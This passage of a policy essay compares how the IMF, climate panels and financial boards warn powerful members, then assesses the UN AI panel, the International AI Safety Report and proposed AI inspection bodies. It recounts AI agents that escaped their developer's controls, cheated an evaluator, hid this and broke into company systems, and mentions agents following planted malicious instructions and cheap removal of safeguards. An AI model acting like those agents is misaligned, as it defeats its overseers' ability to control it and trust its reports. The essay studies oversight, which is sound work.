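The IMF has firmer finances than either organisation. It covers its running costs mainly with income from loans and investments, so no government can cut off its funding by withholding annual dues. But members still control how much it may spend. In April 2026 *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement*, the American Treasury secretary's message to the IMF's steering committee, welcomed a budget with no real growth and suggested freezing the Board's budget and salaries. This may be sensible thrift, but the same statement also told the IMF which subjects to drop, so secure income does not fully protect staff from pressure.

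Single terms are meant to free leaders from campaigning for reappointment. A single, longer term for the IMF's Managing Director would remove one reason to please governments. The head of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office already serves a single six-year term and cannot join the IMF's staff afterwards. The drawback is that an institution cannot keep a good leader for a second term.

Before 2008, the IMF's leaders left too often, a problem that a fixed term would not have solved. The IMF had three Managing Directors and an acting one in the period the evaluators studied. Lamdany and colleagues thought this turnover led to shifting priorities and weak oversight of senior staff.

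### What a standing evaluation office can find out

Outsiders would know much less about why the IMF failed to warn if it had not set up its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) in 2001. In December 2025 the IEO released an evaluation of the IMF's advice on government budgets to feed into a wider review of IMF surveillance, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO’s fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026). The Bretton Woods Project campaigns for changes at the IMF.

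The IEO's 2016 evaluation of the euro crisis shows how hard this work can be. *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* found that IMF staff shared a belief that Europe was different and underestimated the risk that a country inside a currency union could run out of foreign finance.

It also examined the IMF's 2010 loan to Greece. IMF rules allowed a loan that large only if the country's debt was very likely to be sustainable, and staff could not confirm that it was. The IMF therefore created an exception for crises that might spread to other countries. It put the change in the same document as the loan request, without the early and open discussion with Directors that such a change deserved.

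The evaluators could not establish who had made some of the decisions. Staff had prepared many documents outside the normal channels, and nobody could find certain records on sensitive matters. A right to read the files is therefore not enough for an evaluation office, because people who expect an investigation may avoid creating records. An AI body could require staff to record every contact with a government or company about a draft, although some officials would then talk to staff less freely.

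The IEO asked for procedures to limit political intervention in the IMF's technical analysis. Christine Lagarde, then Managing Director, agreed that the analysis should be independent but thought the evaluators had not proved their case, and saw no need for new procedures. Her reply shows that an evaluation office can only recommend changes. The Greek decision came before the 2011 evaluation, so it does not show that the later reforms failed.

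Evaluations also arrive late. The 2011 report came more than three years after the crisis began, and the one on Greece came six years after the loan. An AI body would need some reviews within months.

The IMF has tried to deal with uneven treatment more directly by introducing a procedure in 2016 that lets members complain if they think its surveillance has not been evenhanded. This may help a small country that the IMF has criticized unfairly. It is less likely to reveal that the IMF has been too lenient with the United States, because another government would have to complain, and that government may need American support on something else.

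To look for such cases, a monitoring body could ask outsiders to compare what it wrote about weak and strong members with similar problems, as the IMF's evaluators did for Ireland and the United Kingdom. Close matches would be rare in AI because so few countries have frontier developers. Reviewers could still compare how the body treated large and small companies that failed the same test.

### American pressure in 2025 and 2026

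In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the IMF and the World Bank were "falling short". Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) read this as the strongest hint yet that the White House wanted to align them with President Trump's agenda. Bessent complained that the IMF spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. Fortune reports that he wanted the IMF to be a brutal truth-teller and accused it of "whistling past the graveyard".

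Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, had proposed that the United States leave both institutions, and an article in Fortune describes the relief when Bessent did not announce a withdrawal. The Center for Global Development, a research group, noted that he supported the institutions on the condition that they "stay true to their missions".

The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2025 wrap up* (2025) alleges that their leaders had begun to comply even before he spoke, by censoring their own references to climate and gender to win American favour. The group opposes much of what the IMF does and cannot know the leaders' motives, but the behaviour it describes is what self-censorship would look like.

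In October 2025 Bessent asked for surveillance with "objectivity and evenhandedness" and for harder questions about China's industrial policies (Reuters, *Bessent urges IMF, World Bank to take tougher line on China*, 2025). By April 2026 he thought the IMF and World Bank were moving in a "constructive way" (AFP, 2026).

A powerful member can shape the IMF's warnings by influencing which subjects they cover, without changing any sentence about itself. This is a danger even when the member's requests are legitimate. Members are entitled to decide what the IMF works on, economists can reasonably disagree about whether climate change belongs in its reports, and it is proper to ask for more frankness about China. Bessent's April 2026 statement welcomed the IMF's surveillance review as a chance to narrow its scope and do more on trade imbalances. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder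 on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) notes that the review followed criticism from the IMF's largest shareholder. The IMF planned to finish the review before its October 2026 meetings.

### Has the IMF become more candid?

In April 2025, despite the pressure, the IMF cut its forecast for world growth that year by half a percentage point, to 2.8%, and linked the cut to American tariffs.

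The IMF's full review of the United States took much longer. These reviews normally begin around May and end in July, but in 2025 the IMF postponed the start to the end of the year in the hope of calmer conditions. The Board's discussion was due on 1 April 2026, about a year after the main tariffs began. A small country with an equally disruptive policy might have got the same delay, but the IMF's most detailed assessment still came too late to influence the original tariff decision.

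Charles Collyns assessed the staff's preliminary statement in *Is the IMF being too soft on its biggest shareholder?* (2026), published by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance. Collyns has written IMF reports on the United States, read them as a US Treasury official, and run the IEO. He found that the statement made many critical points, including the need to protect the central bank's independence, which earlier reports had not had to mention. But he thought it said too little about the harm that tariffs and rising American debt could do to other countries.

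Two months later, Mühleisen found the finished report candid and criticised the IMF for not publicising it. The two judgements can both be right, because journalists first saw the shorter statement, which was milder than the report.

Britain provides evidence from outside the United States. In April 2013 Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist, said the British government was "playing with fire" by cutting its budget so fast. In September 2022 the IMF publicly urged Britain to reconsider large tax cuts. The 2022 statement was blunt and concerned a powerful member, but it came after the pound had hit a record low, so it added little to what was already obvious from the markets.

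IMF staff are clearly willing to contradict rich countries about taxes, spending and trade, but they were willing to do much of this before 2008 too, so the examples are weak evidence that the reforms worked. A better test would be a prominent warning about a large country's banks while its government and most investors thought them safe. There is stronger evidence that staff have become better analysts than that they have become braver. OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026) argues that the IMF failed to do its job in the early 2000s but that its analysis of currencies has improved since.

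### When a warning does harm

Public warnings can cause the damage they describe. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and depositors queued to withdraw their money the next day. The evaluation's outside advisers thought that IMF criticism was mostly likely to upset markets in smaller countries. This is plausible, since investors have many other sources of information about the American economy. If the advisers are right, fear of causing a panic is a poor reason to treat the largest members most gently.

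Private warnings avoid causing panic, but some officials could not remember the ones they received before 2008. Computer security researchers have a better method, which is often to report a flaw to the company in writing and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. An AI body could do the same with a dangerous model, leaving out details that would help criminals. It would need a shorter deadline if the developer was already using the model, and permission to wait longer if publication would put people in danger.

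Frequent alarms also cause harm because critics could use any that prove mistaken to dismiss the next one. After Blanchard's warning, the British economy grew faster than the IMF had forecast, and Lagarde admitted in 2014 that the IMF had got this wrong. The BIS called for higher interest rates in 2011, partly to contain inflation, but inflation in most rich countries then stayed low for years.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when disasters are rare. Suppose a body assesses 1,000 cases, 50 of them dangerous. It detects 40 of the 50 and wrongly issues warnings about 10% of the 950 safe cases, or 95. Only 40 of its 135 warnings, about 30%, are correct. Readers who expect every warning to come true will soon stop listening, even though a case that receives a warning is about six times as likely to be dangerous as the average case.

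The body can protect its reputation by stating the 30% probability in each warning and publishing how its warnings turn out. If about three in ten of those dangers prove real, it has judged them well. This works for faults that inspectors can later confirm, such as a failed safeguard, but much less well for catastrophes, because there may never be enough of them to check its estimates.

The last worry is that an offended member will leave. Collyns describes an IMF that wants to be both a ruthless truth-teller and a trusted adviser, while also needing large countries' votes and money. He doubts that blunter criticism would change many decisions in Washington. But he thinks softness towards the United States weakens the IMF's influence elsewhere, because other members begin to doubt its analysis. A body that defers to a powerful member can therefore lose influence over the members most willing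 to listen.

Withdrawal is a real threat, but candid criticism has seldom been the cause. The United States stopped paying UNESCO because of Palestine's membership, and in 2025 it complained about the IMF's work on climate and gender. It stayed in the FATF after receiving a low rating in 2016, and in the IAEA after the agency's inspectors contradicted the case for war in Iraq. These examples may understate the risk of candour, because a body that expects a member to leave may withhold its criticism, and then there is no departure to observe. A member is also more likely to stay if it would lose something by leaving. The United States uses the FATF's standards to put pressure on other countries, and would lose that advantage if it left.

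## Scientific panels on AI that already report to governments

The United States has withheld its support from both of the international scientific panels that report to governments on AI. In February 2026 it voted against the proposed members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and declined to back that month's edition of the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel had not yet published anything, so the vote cannot have been a response to blunt criticism from the panel.

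Neither panel can test a model or demand a company's records, so it is fair to judge both by whether they warn governments as clearly as public evidence allows and whether they are equally clear about everyone.

### The rules of the UN panel

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, set up the UN's scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, gives the panel 40 members. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent governments or employers. The Secretary-General picks the candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

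This limit gives powerful countries much less weight than they have in the IMF. The United States has two of the 40 seats, or 5%, compared with about a sixth of IMF votes. China also has two seats. Most of the other 36 members come from countries with no frontier developer to protect, though they may also know less about how such a developer works.

The panel writes one report a year, plus thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It reviews existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means it can inform decisions but not recommend any. This only slightly limits its candour, because it can warn of a problem without proposing a remedy.

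The ban on military subjects limits the panel more. The panel has left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. It could not warn about an AI system in the American or Chinese armed forces, however strong the published evidence was.

Governments can also end the panel. In the session that begins in September 2027, a few months after the panel's first full annual report is due, the Assembly may decide whether to continue it. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the panel needs to keep a majority of governments content, not any particular one. Its members might worry more about offending a large bloc of countries than the United States.

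The resolution does not explain how the panel should review drafts or settle disagreements. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke blames this on the negotiators, who could not agree on the details and accepted vague wording. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write these rules and then apply them.

Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to represent 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. These countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was run, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and they mostly won. The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The developing countries'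 worry was reasonable, since governments can easily ignore a report they had no part in, but the United States and China could have used the same channel to influence the panel.

### Why the United States voted against the members

The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The delegate complained that the selection had not been transparent and warned against giving authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. In a statement carried by Euronews (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

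The panel has no power to regulate, so it cannot dictate anything. The concern about authoritarian influence is harder to dismiss, since the Assembly that appoints the members includes many authoritarian governments. But a member's nationality is a poor guide to their loyalties. For example, the UN lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, but she is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

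American opposition may have made the panel freer to criticise American companies, because a government that already rejects the panel has less left to withhold as a penalty. The United States can still hurt the panel indirectly, because it is the UN's largest funder and the panel's staff support comes out of the UN's existing resources. But the US government is also best placed to act on a warning about an American developer, and it can dismiss the warning as coming from a body it never accepted.

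### Members from technology companies, and the donors

CTV News reported that the members included Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab. Oweke counts four members, or a tenth of the panel, whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Barral is French and Tadesse is Ethiopian, so neither takes an American seat. The rule on affiliations allows two people from each company but doesn't limit how many can come from the industry as a whole.

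A panel without access to unreleased models has good reason to include people who know how companies build them. But a company employee who serves in a personal capacity can still lose their job. Oweke points out that some of these companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no declarations by individual members in the panel's first report. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can exclude a member from work on a subject. They stress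 that missing declarations are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum is not an opponent of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

The panel relies on voluntary contributions, which may come from states, companies or foundations. The named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. None of the three governments is a leading AI power, so the panel does not depend directly on the countries it most needs to watch. But Tucker and colleagues could find no amounts or conditions for the donations, so outsiders cannot tell how much losing one donor would hurt the panel.

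Ahmed (2026) reported in the British news site Byline Times on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). According to the headline, which mentions OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

This does not show that anyone changed a finding. Four days earlier, the panel had published a critical brief about an incident at OpenAI, which would be surprising if it were protecting OpenAI for the sake of its funders. A conflict of interest could more subtly affect which companies or dangers the panel examines first. Readers cannot check for that until the panel publishes its members' interests and explains how it chooses its subjects.

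### Whom the July 2026 report names

The United Nations report of July 2026 is a good test of whether the panel will say where a risk lies, because several of its examples come from well-known cases.

| Finding | Whom the panel named | Whom it left out |
|---|---|---|
| A few countries and companies control AI and its supply chain | The United States, China, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia | Nobody obvious |
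| A model can find software flaws that people had missed for decades | Anthropic, for its Mythos model | Nobody obvious |
| A cloned voice told people not to vote in a primary election | Only "a sitting Head of State" | Joe Biden and the United States |
| A platform allegedly favoured one candidate before a court annulled the election | Romania's constitutional court, in a footnote | TikTok, and Russia, which Romanian intelligence had linked to the interference |
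| A chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old boy shortly before his suicide | Nobody | Character.AI |
| AI models rate countries with tighter control of the media more favourably | None of the 37 countries studied | The countries concerned |

Newspapers around the world had published the names that the report omitted from the Biden, TikTok and Character.AI cases. The panel may have wanted to avoid taking sides in a legal dispute, and TikTok contested the finding about its platform. But a minister who read only the report would not learn which company to question.

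The panel named countries more readily when it described the benefits of AI. It credited AI with helping to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease, and described health workers in Rwanda who welcomed an AI tool in their own language. But it discussed AI surveillance of whole populations without naming any government that does it.

The report contains no adverse finding about a named government's conduct. The passages on concentration come closest, because they show how much other countries depend on the United States and China. The panel also mentioned "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" but did not say who has that power, although a recent example was available. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, an American export control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

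The report also gives little sense of how likely different outcomes are. The panel set out economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold. On the worst dangers, it wrote only that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The panel did better on prominence and timing. The report's executive summary starts with the benefits, much as IMF reports did, but the accompanying press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), opened with the panel's central warning about safeguards, and no optimistic headline offset it. The panel also warned that existing oversight could not adequately handle the risk of losing control of AI agents. The report came out on 1 July, when OpenAI's agents were already breaking out of their restrictions but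 the public did not yet know.

The 40 members expressed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the report, and none had to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel is supposed to document disagreement but played it down. They also wonder why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's best-known members.

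Other critics thought the panel was too gentle with companies. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, complained that the panel described the harm chatbots do to children without naming the profit motive behind it. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argued that the panel's focus on what AI systems can do leaves out the people who build them. The omission of Character.AI supports their complaint, though some of these critics would prefer a different report altogether.

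### The brief on OpenAI's agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more specific in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it released on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief summarises the incident in which agents escaped OpenAI's controls between May and July, during cybersecurity training and tests. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

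The panel had no access of its own and worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. This was the only brief it had published by the end of September, though it had also planned briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment.

Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said in the press release that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that conflicts with what humans want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping these agents therefore did not show that humans could control more capable ones.

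The brief comes much closer to a candid warning than the July report. It names the company and points to a danger still ahead, and the panel released it when many leaders might notice. It came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, much faster than the IMF's first analysis of subprime mortgages.

The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel wrote that some experts find human extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. This is honest, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preparing.

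The panel could report its members' own estimates, labelled as judgments rather than measurements. Suppose ten of the forty members put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 0.1%, twenty put it at 2%, and ten put it at 20%. The median is 2%, but the average is about 6% because of the ten highest estimates. A government would learn much more from those figures than from being told that "experts disagree". The members might all be wrong. Some would also refuse to answer, and the panel would have to publish how many.

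Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a problem inside the model. In their view, OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They would rather make companies liable for damage than rely on technical repairs. The panel discussed liability but thought that causation and reasonable care would be hard to establish for advanced AI.

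The panel did acknowledge ordinary failings. The first lesson in its press release is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", which leaves out who overlooked them, although it could only have been the companies. The critics are less convincing when they assume the problem must lie with either the model or the company, not both. If a training method produces agents that hide their actions, the company is responsible for using it, and other companies that use similar methods need to know about the flaw.

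The brief cannot show whether the panel is evenhanded, because it concerns a single American case. Xinhua, China's state news agency, took advantage of this in its Chinese coverage. The headline of Shang (2026), *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*, was about "American" agents overstepping their limits, while the headline of Xinhua's English report from the same day, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), did not mention any country. Rival governments will use accurate warnings in this way whatever the panel does. The panel can protect itself by being just as specific the next time a Chinese developer's agents cause serious damage and the facts become public.

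Two days after the brief came out, Bengio told the UN Security Council that governments should license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. This made the panel's position less clear, because the panel itself is not allowed to recommend policy. Scientists have every right to give their own opinions, as Rajan did at Jackson Hole, but a government that dislikes licensing can now dismiss the panel's findings as one side's case for it.

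### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley Park, Britain, and the British government chose Bengio to chair it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

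Bengio, the chair, has final responsibility for the text, and he and the writers decide what goes into it. An advisory panel comments on drafts and can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union, nominated the panel's members.

The United States was one of the report's backers in 2025. It commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to put its name to the final version, as Bengio confirmed. The report could still come out because it didn't need every government's agreement. Nobody outside the American government knows whether it disliked the contents or was losing interest in international bodies, having left the World Health Organization a few weeks earlier.

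A government does not endorse the report's findings by nominating an adviser, and the report makes no policy recommendations. China can therefore support the report without accepting anything in it about Chinese models.

The writers mostly record disagreement in the text itself. In the 2025 edition, they wrote that experts differed greatly over how likely humans were to lose control of AI in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Advisers can also have an objection printed. In the interim edition of May 2024, the Irish nominee objected that the language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what anyone did. Signed objections are useful because readers can judge them for themselves and the writers do not have to weaken the main text.

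Giving a chair this much discretion avoids the bland text that results when everyone has to approve it, but makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgement. A timid chair could soften the findings without any government asking, and an alarmed one could overstate them. The advisers and more than 100 contributors reduce this risk, though the chair also has a large say in who contributes.

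Under the definition of a candid warning, the report has much the same weaknesses as the UN panel's. The summary of the 2026 edition reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This finding was alarming and prominently placed, but the summary did not name the companies, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced such decisions. It also gave no probability that somebody would succeed in making such a weapon.

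The two panels are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel's July report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including that developers know more about their models' safety than outsiders do. As with the IMF and the Federal Reserve before 2008, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

### How governments approve climate summaries

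The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. Its scientists write a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers, which is the part most officials read. Delegates from the member governments then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report without negotiating each sentence.

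| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair and the writers | Governments, if the scientists agree that the text is accurate |
| What a government's support means | It voted for the members | It nominated an adviser | It agreed to every sentence |
| How long the work takes | A year for a report, about two months for the first brief | About a year, with shorter updates in between | Six to seven years for a full cycle |
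| American position in 2026 | Voted against the members | Declined to back the report | Announced that it would leave |

The best evidence that government approval weakens findings comes from a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that governments had insisted on removing any text that made one of them uncomfortable, and that almost 75% of the summary's text on international cooperation had disappeared. Governments also cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which would have shown how fast emissions were growing in large developing countries such as China. The charts stayed in the full report, where far fewer ministers would see them.

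Governments can use their approval of the summary to remove the name of a country or company, even if they cannot change the underlying science. The scientists can reject inaccurate wording, but a summary that leaves out a true sentence is still accurate, so they could not prevent the removal.

Approval does, however, make it harder for governments to dismiss a finding later as the opinion of foreign scientists. In 2021 all the IPCC's member governments, including large oil producers such as Saudi Arabia and Russia, agreed to a summary stating that it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. Other countries can quote that statement in negotiations, and campaigners can quote it in court. The word "unequivocal" also shows that approved text is not always vague. The IPCC is more precise about likelihood than either AI panel, because it uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means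 a chance of at least 90%.

A government can still withdraw support for findings it has approved. At the climate talks in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC, after decades of helping to approve its findings.

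Line-by-line approval would work badly for reports on AI. If the UN panel's brief had needed every member state's consent, the United States could have insisted on removing OpenAI's name, and China could have done the same for a Chinese company. Approval is also slow. Oweke notes that the IPCC's procedures have grown harder as climate change has become more politicised. In its July report, the UN panel cited a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, that length would double at least ten times during a six-year cycle, and the systems a report described would be out of use by the time governments approved it.

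Because governments don't approve the UN panel's reports, however, none has committed itself to anything in them. The Assembly could get part of the benefit of approval by reversing the IPCC's order. The panel would publish first, on its own authority, and governments would then vote on a short list of its findings, with each country's vote on record. A powerful country could publicly reject a finding about its own companies but could not delete it. Some governments would refuse to vote, and the panel might soften its findings to win more support. But the scientists' original text would already be public, so readers could compare it with what governments accepted.

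## Proposed AI bodies with powers to test or inspect

A scientific panel can warn about an unreleased model only after somebody with access has published the evidence. In autumn 2026, many political leaders asked for a body that could check for itself. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A candidate to succeed him wanted AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

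A body that inspects AI would need both access and the right to publish what it finds about its most powerful members. The IMF's experience in Switzerland showed that access alone is not enough. Many of the proposals are vague about the right to publish.

### An "IAEA for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, made public in 2025) sets out a detailed design for an International AI Agency. The agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies kept to them, and help poorer countries get access to AI. It would focus on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

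The agency's staff would start by comparing what companies had published with the law and with the findings of government testers. Later they would monitor data centres remotely, and only after that visit them. In one method Belfield describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run cannot answer in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use but not what for.

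This would reveal a secret training run, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. The agency would need the national testing institutes to determine that, and Belfield wanted them to start evaluating models first. Belfield expected them to share their results "at the very least confidentially with partners and likely publicly", perhaps with some details removed. The most important question, whether the results would be published, is therefore still open. If the institutes shared a finding about an American model only with partner governments, most countries would hear nothing.

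Belfield proposes enforcing the standards by denying advanced chips to countries that do not comply. This could be effective, since many of the steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies each. But it would threaten China far more than the United States, whose companies design most of these chips. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a harsh report was a pretext for an export ban. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, which would strengthen that suspicion.

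The agency's duty to spread the benefits of AI might also make it less candid. In 1974 the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An AI agency that needed Google's help to bring AI to African hospitals would have a reason not to embarrass Google. But many poorer countries might not join an agency that offered only inspections.

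In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) also wants a body like the IAEA, but is more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Gomes cites researchers who weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. An inspector at the original developer's office would never see such a change. Gomes therefore wants chips with a built-in way to verify what they have been used for, though older chips without this feature will remain in use for years.

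### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries. Its auditors would check whether a country's AI rules met an international standard and whether its regulators enforced them. Other members could refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, or to sell it specialised chips. The researchers borrowed the idea from the Financial Action Task Force and from the UN agencies for shipping and aviation.

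A government might accept audits of its laws and regulators more easily than foreign inspections of its companies, because its own regulator would still deal with the companies. The Financial Action Task Force's low ratings of American rules on company ownership also show that such a body can criticise a powerful member's laws. But these audits may miss a dangerous product.

A country could hold a valid AI certificate while one of its companies was losing control of a model. A similar failure occurred in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators, and had rated American oversight well above the world average. But the American regulator had left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator grounded the plane two days before the American one did.

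ICAO can be blunt about weaker countries. In 2015 it put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its public website because of safety concerns, and left it there for more than two years. Thailand depends heavily on tourists who arrive by air, so it had good reason to fix the problems.

A certificate that controls trade may also be too valuable to withdraw. In the earlier example, staff deciding whether to warn about a powerful member needed to be 36% sure of the danger when they expected the harm from retaliation to be 30. If withdrawing a founding member's certificate would raise that harm to 80, they would need to be 82% sure. Grades would work better than pass or fail, because auditors could lower a grade without starting a trade dispute.

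### A board of regulators

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in 2023. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 to coordinate their finance ministries, central banks and regulators. That board is not based on a treaty and makes decisions by consensus. Its members review one another's financial rules and publish the results.

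An AI version would have only the information its members shared. Few countries have a regulator that can demand a frontier developer's internal records, so members would have little to share at first. The officials on the board would also be judging their own work and that of colleagues they meet several times a year.

Every year since 2011, however, the financial board has named the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy, a practice that an AI body should copy. The list includes about 30 banks, among them the largest American and Chinese ones, and shows how much extra capital each must hold. Officials agreed on the formula in advance, so no bank can easily claim that it was listed for political reasons.

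A similar list of AI developers would name companies and roughly indicate how much harm each could do. It would not show how likely that harm was, so it could not replace a warning, but it would get governments used to seeing American and Chinese companies in the same table.

### Joint testing by national institutes

The nearest thing to an international testing body is a network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024 by Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member. The network has no inspectors of its own, and each institute answers to its own government.

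The institutes have tested several models together, including AI agents, mainly to compare methods rather than to grade companies. For example, they checked whether a test gives the same result in different languages. This work is slow but necessary, because a company can easily dismiss a bad result if two institutes would have scored the same model differently.

Individual institutes have been much blunter. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But the center is part of the government of a rival country, which wanted customers to choose American AI.

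The testers did not need DeepSeek's permission, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. They would need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. Even a fair network would therefore find it easier to publish bad news about China's open models than about America's closed ones. But the British institute's report on Mythos 5 shows that a tester with access can be just as frank about a closed American model.

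### Early warning and country reviews

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, proposed a global early-warning network centred on the United Nations. They wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Members of the network would share information about new capabilities and incidents, and regularly publish joint tests of frontier models. In an emergency, governments could jointly suspend dangerous research or stop a company from deploying a model.

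The monitoring would rely on "proactive disclosure", so the network would hear about a problem from whoever had the most reason to hide it. One precedent Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite is a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Other countries may find similar evidence of an AI model that breaks into foreign computers, but not of one that only evades monitoring inside its developer's offices.

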